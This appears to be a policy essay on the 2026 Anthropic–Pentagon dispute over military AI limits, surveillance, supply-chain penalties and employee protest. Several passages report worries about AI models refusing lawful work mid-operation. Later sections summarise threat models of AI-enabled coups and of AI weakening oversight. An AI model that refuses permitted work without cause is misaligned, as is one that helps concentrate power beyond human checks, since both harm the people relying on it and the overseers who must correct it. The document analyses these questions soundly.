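### Depending on a supplier that may object

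Michael's other argument is practical. It stems from a question Anthropic asked Palantir about the use of Claude in the Maduro raid. Anthropic called the question routine, but the Pentagon took it as a possible threat to its access. Michael responded by asking what would happen if "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" in the next such fight and left troops at risk (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*). He said he needed a partner "who's not going to wig out in the middle" (Gairola, 2026, *Pentagon tech chief Emil Michael slams Anthropic*).

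Defenders of the Pentagon often compare Anthropic with older contractors. Nathan Leamer, who runs a pro-AI advocacy group, wrote in The Washington Times (2026) that Ford built thousands of B-24 bombers in the Second World War without asking to review the target lists. If anything, the comparison understates the Pentagon's problem. Unlike bombers, AI models refuse some requests because developers train them to, and nobody can reliably predict all the requests they will refuse, as Claude's refusals at the CDC showed.

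The two sides argued about this before a federal appeals court in Washington in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, warned of an "operational veto" and of restrictions inside the software "that the government isn't aware of". Anthropic's lawyer answered that the company could not alter its tools without the military's permission. That answer addresses the fear that Anthropic would interfere with Claude during an operation, but not a refusal that Anthropic trained into the model before delivery, perhaps by accident.

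But that risk comes with every supplier. OpenAI hosts its model itself, so it could interrupt the Pentagon's use of it more easily than Anthropic could. Wiblin adds that the government accepted from OpenAI the same conditions for ending a contract that it had supposedly found intolerable from Anthropic a month earlier. The sensible response is to test the models and have more than one. Michael agreed, saying he wanted all the companies on the same terms "because I need redundancy". His worry was therefore most serious in early 2026, when the Pentagon had no substitute for Claude on its classified networks. It has become less serious since eight companies agreed to supply those networks.

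### When the executive decides what is lawful

An "all lawful uses" standard leaves the limits to Congress only if someone outside the Pentagon can decide what the law means. In national security, the executive branch's own lawyers usually decide, often in secret. The Miller Center's *Losing public law values* describes how agencies and the White House turn to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel for definitive readings of the Constitution. It also warns that AI may weaken other checks, such as leaks and tension between agencies.

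A former CIA lawyer who calls himself "fairly hawkish" explained in In Re Arkansas' *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts* that an agency does not breach a "lawful purposes" clause by doing something only arguably illegal. Courts have decided so few national security cases that not much is clearly illegal, and rulings are hard to get because people must first show that they have standing to sue. He gave the example of the Pentagon using AI, commercial databases and drones to profile every undocumented immigrant in the country. He thought that doing this to citizens would certainly violate the Fourth Amendment, but that the amendment's application to undocumented immigrants was too uncertain for a "lawful purposes" clause to rule the programme out.

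The government has stretched surveillance law before. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* says that the Office of Legal Counsel under George W. Bush claimed the president could authorise the bulk collection of phone and internet records without warrants. Many Justice Department officials threatened to resign. Officials have also used "collect" to mean searching a database rather than adding to it, which let a director of national intelligence deny under oath that the Pentagon's National Security Agency collected data on millions of Americans. Michael's assurance that "we've always complied" is therefore only as reliable as the government's own readings of the law.

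Defenders of the view can point out that Congress ended the phone records programme with the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, which fits Gantt's pattern of exposure, outrage and legislation. But the correction took more than a decade, and Congress acted only after Edward Snowden leaked the details.

They also have a better reply: the same secrecy weakens a company's limits. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and Gantt thinks judges would hesitate to stop a president's military use of AI over a breach of contract. Enforcing the limits might then depend on the government's good faith, which Anthropic doubts. EFF, the digital rights group, sharply criticized the government's "lax interpretation" of surveillance law, but it also wrote that the public should not have to rely on a few people, "whether CEOs or Pentagon officials". Secret interpretation of the law is therefore a strong reason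 to distrust an "any lawful use" term, but a weaker reason to expect a company's limits to work better.

Thompson conceded that, given the Snowden revelations, one might have hoped that telecom companies had taken a stand like Anthropic's. This is awkward for his argument because government lawyers considered the surveillance Snowden revealed lawful at the time. A phone company that refused to cooperate would have been overruling elected officials on its own judgement, which is what Thompson criticizes Amodei for doing.

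### Declining to sell and vetoing

Amy Zegart, a scholar of foreign policy at the Hoover Institution, objected that one company "elected by nobody" should not dictate the conditions of national defence. Henderson, in *Should People Be Free To Deal with the Department of War?*, replied that Anthropic was only stating its own limits, and that nobody elects the people who join the army either. Henderson sees people's freedom not to enlist if they fear how the army will use them as an extra form of accountability, since a government needs volunteers to fight its war.

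A veto would have prevented the Pentagon from acting, but Anthropic's refusal left it free to buy from someone else, as it promptly did. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who believes that the military must control how it uses its tools, accepts this distinction. In *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* (2026), he writes, "Neither side gets to conscript the other."

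One weakness of the enlistment comparison is that soldiers cannot pick their missions once they have joined. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, makes a similar complaint about Anthropic. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, about the California ruling in Anthropic's favour, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argued that it cannot become embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". He thinks the power to withhold a critical technology or set conditions on its use creates a risk even if the supplier does not intend sabotage.

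But Anthropic set its conditions at the start, and the Pentagon worked under them until it decided to change them. Anthropic is more like a recruit who signs up in writing to serve only as a medic. Amodei also said that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations or tried to limit Claude's use "in an ad hoc manner", according to Common Dreams' *Anthropic CEO 'Cannot in Good Conscience Accede' to Pentagon's AI Demand*.

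A written limit comes close to a veto when the government has no other supplier and the company interprets the limit while an operation is under way. In early 2026, the government had no other supplier on its classified networks. Whether the second condition held is less clear, because Michael and the California court read Anthropic's offer of exceptions differently. A limit is not a veto when the government has several suppliers and both sides have defined the limit beforehand.

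Wiblin cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to favour letting AI companies restrict military use as to say the military should use the tools however it wants. The poll suggests that Congress would have public support for writing laws on military use, but it doesn't answer Michael's argument, which was about laws rather than popularity.

### Changing supplier and punishing one

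Many people who want elected officials to set the limits think the government should go no further than buying from another company. Leamer wanted the Pentagon to look to other American suppliers. Rozenshtein compared the threatened supply chain risk designation to a secondary boycott, Gantt called it a "brazen abuse of power", and Altman called the treatment of Anthropic "an extremely scary precedent". When Judge Rita Lin first blocked the measures in March, she wrote that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about its chain of command, according to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon hit with new blow in Orwellian court battle*.

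Others support the penalty too. After Lin's final ruling in August, Michael insisted that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. The America First Policy Institute had filed a brief for the government in the Washington case. In *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, O’Neill (2026) argued that a country at war cannot leave operational control to "a private permission structure". The institute says that once a company is deeply involved in national security, the government may treat "uncertainty, conditionality, and private veto claims" as supply chain concerns.

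The appeal to democracy supports replacing Anthropic but not punishing it. Congress wrote the laws on supply chain risk, and officials who invoke Congress's authority against a company have to follow those laws. Lin found that the officials had not followed them, although the Washington court upheld the parallel designation on 25 September. Even a lawful designation would need a better reason than the fact that Anthropic set conditions on supply, because OpenAI and Google also set conditions.

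Rozenshtein tests his view by imagining a president elected in 2028 who wants to drop xAI because it refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. He thinks that president should be free to drop the company, so he defends the same freedom now. Anyone who also defends the penalty should ask whether they would let that president blacklist xAI.

### Laws that cover the new capability

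If companies should not refuse lawful uses, the protection against governments using AI on their own citizens has to come from the law and the people who enforce it. Michael thinks the law is already good enough, but several people on his side disagree. Thompson writes that many apparent safeguards against surveillance "were actually mostly due to the friction entailed in overcoming them", and that AI removes the friction. Rozenshtein similarly argues that "lawful" covers far more now that software can monitor millions of people at once. If they are right, a promise to obey the law protects people less as AI improves, even if the law stays the same.

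Proponents of this view want new legislation. *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (Schneier on Security, 2026) argues that the Pentagon should maximise its fighting power within the law, and that the public should demand new legal limits when the Pentagon demands uses the public finds unacceptable. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) goes further and would require congressional approval before the executive branch deploys advanced AI in its "most abuse-prone functions". This would involve Congress before any abuse, at a stage when it might otherwise know nothing about the programme.

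Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) describes safeguards for military AI that members of Congress have proposed this year. But when the dispute began, Rozenshtein found that Congress had passed some reporting requirements and no substantive rules on which uses of AI the military could pursue. The technology writer John Gruber (2026) sided with elected leaders over executives, but he also noted that Congress was "absent" from the affair. Michael's account of democracy began with Congress writing the bills. If Congress has not written them, a company that drops its limits leaves the president and the Pentagon to decide which uses to allow, and the courts and voters who are supposed to correct them may not find out what they decided.

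## The view that companies should serve democracies but refuse some uses

Dario Amodei thinks that a supplier should keep serving the government but set some of the limits itself. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published the month before the break with the Pentagon, he summed up this conditional case for democratic leadership in the rule that democracies should use AI for national defence in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

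The rule permits many uses of AI. Amodei wants to help Ukraine and Taiwan defend themselves, and he wants democracies' intelligence services to use AI to weaken autocracies from the inside. He excludes some uses because he thinks democratic governments are dangerous too. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors who might use AI to seize power, democracies with competitive AI second, undemocratic countries with large data centres third, and AI companies like his own fourth.

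Amodei compares armed democracies to an immune system, which fights disease but can also attack the body. The comparison explains why he would not disarm them, but not how far to restrain them. Doctors treat autoimmune disease by suppressing the immune system, which makes patients more prone to infection. If the comparison holds, limits on a democracy's use of AI should also weaken its defence somewhat. In the Pentagon dispute, Amodei answered that his two limits had had almost no such effect.

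### Four dangerous applications

Amodei worries most about four applications: fully autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda and strategic decision-making. On surveillance, he writes that a sufficiently powerful AI could probably break into any computer system, then read and make sense of the communications it found. On propaganda, he points to the hold that chatbots already have over some users, and expects that much stronger models will be able to talk most people into almost any ideology. By strategic decision-making, he means a "virtual Bismarck" that would advise a government on diplomacy, war, the economy and how to use the other three applications.

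He rejects domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda as "entirely illegitimate". He treats the other two differently because democracies need them for defence. Drones have been key to defending Ukraine, and a democracy should have the best strategic advice it can get. He asks for "extreme care and scrutiny" with both, and suggests that branches of government other than the executive might help oversee them.

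Anthropic's two contract limits don't match this division. One covers mass surveillance, which Amodei had rejected outright in January. The other covers autonomous weapons, which belong to the group that needs scrutiny. Anthropic refused to supply them because, as Amodei explained in February, current models are too unreliable and the necessary guardrails do not exist. His February statement does not mention propaganda, which he had also rejected outright in January. A government could therefore accept both limits without promising anything about using Claude to persuade its own population.

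### Why fewer people means fewer safeguards

Amodei's reason for doubting a democracy's safeguards applies even to a government that has behaved well so far. An unlawful order normally has to pass through many people, and any of them may refuse it, delay it or tell a journalist. The Justice Department officials who threatened to resign under George W. Bush were one such safeguard, and Edward Snowden was another when he went to journalists. AI tools need far fewer people to operate them. Amodei mainly fears that there will be too few "fingers on the button", so that one person or a handful could run an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation.

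In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei adds that a seizure of power could happen very quickly or in secret. If no one notices it until it has succeeded, the courts will be too late to stop it.

Of the four applications, the mechanism best fits weapons and surveillance, where AI would replace soldiers and analysts. Propaganda works differently because it acts on the public. Officials may still be free to object, but fewer voters will listen to them. A virtual Bismarck would replace only a few advisers, though they are often the people best placed to tell a leader to stop.

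Drones and surveillance can single out one household, whereas a president cannot govern a country by threatening to bomb it. That democracies have survived nuclear weapons, which also put enormous force in a few hands, is therefore a weak reason to dismiss the danger. A fairer objection is that much of the mechanism is still a forecast. Amodei himself notes that most weapons used in Ukraine are not fully autonomous. The danger from surveillance is closer, because AI models are already good at sorting and summarising huge amounts of text.

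### Limits as a condition of joining a coalition

Anthropic's contract limits bind only the agencies that use Claude. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei proposed laws that would bind the government whichever supplier it used:

- Autonomous weapons, and the systems that direct them, would have to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers. Judges or a legal review panel might control an off switch, or developers might train the systems to seek out legitimate authority.
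- The government could not use fully autonomous weapons against Americans. Ideally the ban would also cover law enforcement.
- Agencies could no longer buy data that Americans have shared with private companies and analyse it in bulk.
- Anyone facing regulatory or legal action by the government would have a right to AI advice at least as capable as the AI the government uses in that action.

None of the four proposals deals with propaganda. The first would put back some of the people who can say no. It would also let a judge switch off a weapon during an operation, deliberately creating the kind of interruption that Emil Michael feared from Anthropic. Amodei could reply that a judge, unlike a supplier, has constitutional authority to do so. The last proposal would increase citizens' power rather than reduce the government's. Read strictly, it would stop an agency from using its best model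 against anyone who lacked access to an equally good one.

Amodei makes such safeguards a condition of belonging to a coalition of democracies, whose members would share chips and chip-making equipment, coordinate safety rules and defend one another. In his 2024 essay, countries earned a share of AI's benefits by supporting the coalition. Now they would also have to reject AI-powered repression and have safeguards similar to those he proposes for the United States. A government that wanted the chips would therefore have a practical reason to protect its citizens from its own AI.

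This incentive should work best on countries that depend on others for chips. It is weakest for the United States, whose companies and export controls the coalition would need. By Amodei's account, US law still allows agencies to buy Americans' data and analyse it in bulk, so the United States does not yet meet the standard he sets for members. He names no body that would judge or expel members, and he promises each country "full authority over its own affairs". Amodei could answer that countries would accept the condition voluntarily, as they do with any treaty, and that he describes the safeguards as goals. But if the United States can treat the safeguards as a goal while other countries must have them to join, the coalition does little to protect Americans.

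### The staff at other companies who backed the limits

In the last week of February, employees of Google and OpenAI circulated an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". According to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*, they asked their leaders to "stand together" and refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for "autonomously killing people without human oversight". They did not call for an end to military work.

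The letter was mostly about bargaining with the Pentagon. A company that refuses alone may lose the contract to a competitor, so each has a reason to give in first. According to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), the signers accused the Pentagon of exploiting this fear and wrote that its strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand". The letter could show staff at the two companies where their colleagues stood, but it could not commit either company, and xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms.

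More than 200 people had signed by the evening of 26 February. By the morning of 2 March there were 691 signers from Google and 96 from OpenAI, according to The New American's *Tech Workers Push Back Against DOD Demands for AI*, and on 10 March Fortune (2026) put the total at nearly 900. The organisers, who said they had no ties to any AI company, verified the signatures but let people sign anonymously, and about half of the first 450 did. The signers on 2 March made up about a third of one per cent of the nearly 200,000 employees at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and roughly one per cent of OpenAI's staff, an estimated 10,000 at most. The share must be higher among people who build AI, since many of Alphabet's employees do other work.

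More than 100 of Google's AI employees also wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, who had already expressed support for Anthropic's position. The Decoder reported that the employees wanted the same limits for Google's model Gemini, and that they worded the surveillance limit to protect "American citizens".

Dean then joined a court brief supporting Anthropic. The signers filed it in a personal capacity on 9 March, hours after Anthropic sued. Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic* reported 37 signers. They also filed a brief in the Washington appeals court four days later, according to the docket published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

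The brief's main claim was technical, that the best current systems cannot safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting. The signers also wrote that such systems should not be available for mass surveillance of Americans. They accepted that there were "various ways to establish these guardrails" but insisted that they "must be in place", according to Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs’ guardrails from government overreach* (2026). A signer could therefore still prefer that Congress, not a company, set the limits. Protect Democracy, the advocacy group whose lawyers filed the brief, considers the contractual limits essential because adequate law and oversight are missing.

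The signers also used the democratic-lead argument against the government. They wrote that punishing a leading American AI company would harm the country's "industrial and scientific competitiveness" (quoted in Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI and Google employees back Anthropic over basic human rights safeguards*). If the aim is to stay ahead of China, it makes little sense to damage one of the companies that provide the lead.

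OpenAI and Google accepted the Pentagon's general terms despite these appeals, and some staff left. Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI's head of hardware and robotics, resigned over its Pentagon deal. Alex Turner, who had tried to stop Google's deal from the inside, argues in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that a company can help democracies compete with China and still turn down some of Trump's demands. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the research engineer Sofia Liguori also left Google DeepMind in October, citing its current military contracts. *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026) relays a BBC report that other staff had left or were preparing to leave.

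### Who decides what is autocratic

Amodei's rule leaves open who decides whether a use of AI makes a democracy more like its adversaries. It is also vague, because democracies share many features with autocracies, such as armies and spy services, that do not make them autocratic. The rule makes more sense if it excludes uses that bring a democracy closer to having a government its people can no longer resist or remove. It would then allow an autonomous drone to defend Taiwan but exclude mass surveillance and mass propaganda.

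People who share Amodei's fears disagree about which uses to refuse. Fortune reported that Kalinowski objected to domestic surveillance "without judicial oversight". That wording could allow a large programme supervised by a court, which Anthropic's limit would still forbid. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* described an appeal in which employee groups rejected the Pentagon's demands and also asked Google, Microsoft and Amazon to disclose their contracts with immigration and border agencies, which the groups called "repressive".

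In April hundreds of Google's AI researchers asked the company to refuse all classified defence work. Their reasons were that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes", according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). Amodei had much the same reasons for his two limits, but he wanted to keep doing classified work.

Opponents such as O'Neill of the America First Policy Institute conclude that companies should not apply such a rule to the government at all. Amodei agrees that military decisions belong to the Pentagon, and calls the choice of contractors its "prerogative". He uses the rule to decide what Anthropic will sell. He also turned it into two written limits, which meant he did not have to judge every operation by how autocratic it looked.

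In June Amodei wrote that he doubted AI could safely be "fully entrusted to either governments or companies", and he wants independent checks on both. His long-term view of who should decide is therefore close to that of his critics, who want Congress to write the rules. They disagree about what a supplier should do until Congress acts. The managers at Amodei's company are unelected and could misread the rule, but a supplier that waits for Congress before refusing any use is also choosing how its model will be used in the meantime.

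### Limits that protect only Americans

The limits on surveillance cover people in the United States or, in some versions, only its citizens. Amodei supports lawful foreign intelligence, the court brief refers to "the American people", and the letter to Dean refers to citizens. A limit that covers only citizens would not protect a noncitizen living in Texas. None of the versions would stop the United States from using AI to watch the whole population of another country.

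This fits poorly with Amodei's wider principles. In January he called for an international taboo on the worst abuses of AI and suggested that large-scale surveillance with powerful AI should in some cases count as a crime against humanity. If surveillance and propaganda alone could subdue a country, as he fears, foreigners have reason to worry about American surveillance even though American police cannot arrest them.

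His best reply is that the limit has a narrower purpose, which is to give Americans special protection from their own government because it can jail them and because they, as voters, are supposed to control it. Foreign intelligence is also central to the democratic-lead argument, since no one can defend Taiwan without watching China's armed forces. That justifies spying on armies and governments, but it does not obviously justify mass surveillance of ordinary people abroad, least of all in allied democracies. Two members of Amodei's coalition could watch each other's residents and exchange the results without either conducting domestic surveillance. His membership conditions would have to rule this out explicitly.

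The limit on autonomous weapons does more to protect foreigners, who would be the most likely targets. The open letter refers simply to killing "people". But Amodei justified this limit mainly by saying that current models are unreliable and put American troops and civilians at risk, so the protection may not last once the models improve.

### Supplying a government one regards as dangerous

Amodei ranks democratic governments second among the actors who might misuse AI, yet he offered the Pentagon nearly everything it wanted. He wrote in February that his "strong preference" was to keep serving it with the two limits in place. Critics can fairly ask why someone who fears what a government might do to its citizens would make that government more capable in almost every other way.

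A company can consistently serve a democratic government and refuse some uses, just as people want the police to have guns and also want rules about when they may shoot. Amodei thinks that the danger from China is greater than the danger at home, that only armed democracies can counter it, and that a few uses account for most of the danger at home. A company that accepts all this should supply the government but refuse those few uses.

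The last of these claims is the weakest, because a capability supplied for one purpose often serves another. Anthropic's policy for national security customers allowed offensive cyber operations, and hacking is the first step in Amodei's own account of AI surveillance. A model that can break into a foreign ministry's computers can also break into a newspaper's. The contract would still forbid using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, but that protection would depend on the government keeping its word. Data analysis raises the same problem, since a tool for finding foreign agents may differ from one for finding dissidents only in the records it searches.

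Amodei can reply that refusing every capability with a possible domestic use would leave almost nothing to supply, and would give up the defence of democracies to prevent an abuse that may never happen. This is a good reply if the government usually obeys the law and courts or legislators can catch it when it doesn't. It is much weaker if the government ignores the courts and legislators, because the two refused uses cover only a small part of what it could do to its citizens with AI. OpenAI's principles allow for suspending or ending a government partnership, but Amodei does not say in his essays how far a democracy's safeguards must erode before a supplier should stop serving it.

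## The view that the argument no longer justifies serving such a government

Some critics think the US government has already passed the point at which a supplier should stop serving a democracy, a point Amodei leaves undefined. They make three arguments. The first concerns whether a government that represses people still counts as a democracy for this purpose. The second is that the AI a company supplies may itself destroy the safeguards. The third is that officials and companies use the race with China to excuse powers that people would otherwise refuse them. Someone can accept any of these arguments without the others, and they lead to different conclusions about which clients to refuse.

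### What makes a government democratic

The case for democratic leadership in AI is based on the safeguards that democracies have. If a government stops respecting those safeguards, a supplier loses its main reason for preferring that government to its rivals.

Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries' political rights and civil liberties, similarly distinguishes democratic powers from authoritarian ones by their greater respect for civil liberties and due process, and by oversight from judges and legislators. It applies this standard in an analysis that criticises the Trump administration's immigration crackdown for its AI surveillance and disregard of due process.

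Alex Turner began campaigning inside Google DeepMind in January 2026, after Department of Homeland Security (DHS) officers shot dead Renée Good and Alex Pretti, whom he describes as peaceful citizens. He learned that Google sold cloud services to the agencies involved and tried to make it stop. When the Pentagon demanded "all lawful use", he told colleagues that the word "lawful" offered little reassurance. The Pentagon had claimed it was legal to kill more than 150 people off the coast of Venezuela, most of whom he thought were probably innocent fishermen.

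The employee groups that called the immigration agencies "repressive" in February put the Pentagon in the same class, since the full phrase that Bloomberg quoted was "other repressive state agencies". Platformer, a technology newsletter, wrote that the dystopia Anthropic wanted to prevent "is already materializing".

The classification argument works better against an agency than against a whole country. Freedom House credits democracies with "better" respect for rights, which is a matter of degree, and notes that federal courts have ruled against some of the overreach. The United States also spied on its citizens before the Church Committee exposed it in the 1970s, and few people would say this made it as bad as the Soviet Union. A critic therefore has to say how much repression is too much. Even past that point, Taiwan would need defending, and a supplier might reasonably prefer a repressive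 government that voters can remove to one they can't.

### What AI does to the safeguards

A critic who thinks well of the present government can still object that AI would weaken whatever restrains it. Amodei fears this because AI tools need so few people to operate them, and *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (Tokson, 2025) applies the same reasoning to policing. Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, gives the example of South Korea in 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to take over the National Assembly. Staff and legislators barricaded the doors and pushed the soldiers back. When an opposition spokeswoman grabbed one soldier's rifle, he pointed it at her, but he backed down after she asked whether he was ashamed. An automated system would have followed its orders without leaking them to the press afterwards.

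Surveillance can also stop opposition before it becomes open resistance. Tokson cites early evidence that fewer people protest once public safety agencies acquire AI surveillance. Cameras that catch every minor offense could also give the police grounds to arrest almost anyone, since nearly everyone speeds or jaywalks at some point. He writes that current law would allow an arrest and a search for such offenses. Officials could then single out their opponents without breaking the law, so a promise of "lawful" use is even less reassuring.

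*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, extends the argument from the police to the whole state. It argues that sufficiently advanced AI could replace soldiers, civil servants and other workers while obeying one leader, even in an established democracy. The leader might not need armed robots, because loyal AI systems in the civil service could greatly strengthen surveillance, censorship and the targeting of opponents.

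A government can also buy a tool for one purpose and later use it for another. In The Innovator's *How AI Is Fueling The Age Of Mass Surveillance*, the AI governance specialist Kay Firth-Butterfield says critics worry that the government could use Palantir's immigration enforcement platform against any group it considered a problem.

Tokson and Forethought both propose safeguards, and neither concludes that companies should stop supplying the government. Tokson wants courts to supervise AI camera systems, perhaps by limiting searches of footage to serious crimes that someone has already reported. He also suggests letting local civilian boards decide which crimes AI may police. Forethought wants governments to buy military AI from several providers and to ensure that nobody controls enough of it to stage a coup. A critic who cites these warnings as grounds for refusing to supply the government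 must also argue that such safeguards will not arrive in time, or that this government will not accept them.

The causation argument may also support a broader conclusion than some critics want. If the danger comes from the technology, a well-behaved democracy should worry about it too, and a change of president would not remove it. A supplier who accepts the argument has to ask whether each product replaces people who might refuse an order. A model that watches a city's cameras replaces many more such people than one that summarises supply reports.

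Concentrating on the armed forces may also be a mistake. Brooks (2025), in *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy*, argues that a narrow focus on civil-military relations obscures the risk from means of coercion that recent technology has made possible. If Brooks is right, a company that refuses to supply the Pentagon but supplies police forces and immigration agents may have refused the less dangerous client.

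### The race with China as an excuse

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defended the end of its commitment not to work on weapons by saying that Google needed to work with governments so that democratic values would win. Turner replies that even if the world would fall to authoritarianism unless the United States adopted autonomous weapons, Google would not have to give the Pentagon everything it asked for, because it could supply the uses that help against China and withhold the rest.

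Turner had drafted a 25-page framework for doing this, which ruled out untargeted profiling and autonomous targeting without human control but allowed missile defence. He sent it to Hassabis on 1 April, and Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They never gave Turner an assessment, and Google signed its deal with the Pentagon that month.

Turner's argument therefore better supports Amodei's position, that a company should serve the government but refuse some uses, than a complete refusal. It becomes a reason to stop only if the government rejects every condition. According to Platformer, this is close to what happened, because Hegseth's Pentagon was outraged that Anthropic would set any limits at all. But OpenAI did get some limits, at least on paper.

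Talk of a race can do harm even when it is sincere. Forethought expects armed forces to be cautious about fully autonomous systems, but thinks competition could still rush militaries into using them without adequate safeguards. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) warned during the Anthropic dispute that the risks to soldiers and civilians were growing as the Pentagon raced to adopt commercial AI. Hegseth had openly accepted such risks for the sake of speed in his January memorandum.

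Forethought also warns that if rapid progress made one country dominant over all the others, whoever seized power in that country might end up controlling the rest of the world. A larger American lead would therefore make the outcome worse if the United States stopped being a democracy.

The rivalry with China is still real. A practical test of any power officials ask for is whether it would help counter China. Finding Chinese agents in the United States would help, but compiling files on Americans with no link to any foreign state would not. Many requests fall somewhere in between, and people outside the government rarely know enough to judge them.

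### What the staff who resigned were refusing

The employees who resigned or objected publicly differed over which clients to refuse, and some did not want to refuse the government at all. Caitlin Kalinowski, who left OpenAI in March, wrote that "AI has an important role in national security", according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026). She thought the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons "deserved more deliberation than they got". She said she was mainly concerned with the process, and she praised Sam Altman. Her complaint was about one contract, and someone who fully accepted the democratic-lead argument could have made it.

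Turner wanted Google to stop serving particular agencies within DHS, but he would have accepted military work on binding terms. He left on 9 June. *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* concludes that society "cannot rely on ethics-motivated people standing firm", and calls for binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually legislation. Turner had hoped that Jeff Dean, who signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons, would threaten to resign over the deal. Dean had left Google by early August, but Turner knew of no public evidence that the Pentagon deal was the reason.

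In April, Google employees, including more than 20 directors, vice-presidents and senior researchers, wrote to their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to refuse all classified work. According to ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*, they reasoned that classified networks have no connection to the public internet, so mass surveillance or autonomous killing could happen on them without Google's staff knowing. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* quotes the signers as writing that refusing such work was "the only way to guarantee" that Google would not become associated with these harms.

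That reasoning would apply to any president, since a trustworthy government has secret networks too. It would also exclude work that few people object to, such as missile defence. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage with AI, and the company gave up the contract. The signers had less effect this time, and Google went ahead with the deal. In May, Fortune (2026) reported a growing backlash inside the company, with several employees criticising the deal in public.

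*我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026) relays BBC interviews with two people who resigned from Google DeepMind in October. One of them, the researcher Andreas Kirsch, thought Google's oversight was too weak for military and classified work and for the safe development of superintelligence. It seemed to him that Google could not veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI and knew little about them. Stronger governance might meet that objection.

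It would not satisfy Sofia Liguori, the research engineer who left the same month. She told Biddle that she opposed military work on moral grounds. She had joined DeepMind in 2023 and worked on routing power through the electrical grid more efficiently. She began to question her role when she learned that Google supplied AI tools to Israel's military. The day after Google announced its Pentagon deal, she stopped working and took sick leave and holiday. In her resignation letter she called racing to deploy AI agents in today's society a "net evil". She would presumably still object under a different president, because she doesn't want to help any armed force kill people. Google told the BBC that it reviews government contracts through a consistent process, applies its AI principles to them and protects staff who raise concerns. Liguori said that people at the company feared retaliation.

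Altman has criticised companies that withdraw because they dislike who is in power. None of these four people gave that as their reason. Turner comes closest, since he blames Trump and Hegseth for intimidating the companies, but he asked for lasting rules rather than a boycott until the next election. Yet the classification argument most naturally supports refusing a single administration, because if a government can lose its standing through its behaviour, a better-behaved successor should regain it.

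### Whether a democracy could still correct itself

The strongest reply to all these critics is that a democracy's mistakes are easier to undo. When a democracy abuses AI, its voters can remove the officials responsible, and its courts can restrain them in the meantime. An autocracy that no longer needs human enforcers may never fall. A supplier should therefore tolerate a good deal of misconduct in Washington if the alternative is a permanent dictatorship led from Beijing. South Korea's experience supports this reply as well as Tokson's warning, because people inside a working democracy resisted and stopped the takeover.

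The critics can answer that AI could remove the means of correcting a government. Forethought thinks that strikes and civil disobedience might achieve nothing after an AI-enabled coup, because AI could do the strikers' work. The new ruler could replace even the allies who helped in the coup, and might stay in power indefinitely, which is the permanent dictatorship that the supplier was trying to prevent. Tokson's evidence about protest suggests a milder danger, in which elections continue but the opposition finds it harder to organise.

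This answer defeats part of the reply, because a supplier can't rely on a democracy's ability to recover while selling it the tools that would destroy that ability. But it doesn't show that recovery has become impossible in the United States, or that every sale makes recovery less likely. Forethought itself believes that countermeasures could reduce the risk of a coup to very low levels if work on them begins immediately, and that no leader could remove all the countermeasures alone.

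A supplier therefore has some reason to keep serving a government and let voters deal with the abuse if the abuse leaves elections, courts and the press working. But if it would disable those institutions, the next election could come too late. The reply is also a weak defence of supplying domestic surveillance, the use most likely to interfere with correcting abuses at home.

### Whom to supply instead

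Someone who would stop serving the executive still needs a plan for China and for oversight at home. Companies could supply the institutions that are supposed to restrain the executive with AI. Forethought recommends building technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive, and sharing advanced capabilities among several independent parties so that no small group has them to itself. A company could go further and sell to Congress and the courts while refusing the president's agencies. That would not help defend Taiwan. Good AI would help legislators and judges get through contracts and disclosures much faster, but they can only analyse the records they obtain, and the executive holds most national security secrets.

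Turner suggests a less drastic step than ending sales to the government. He argues that even if the government had forced Google to sign, the company could have used its enormous influence to lobby Congress for legal safeguards.

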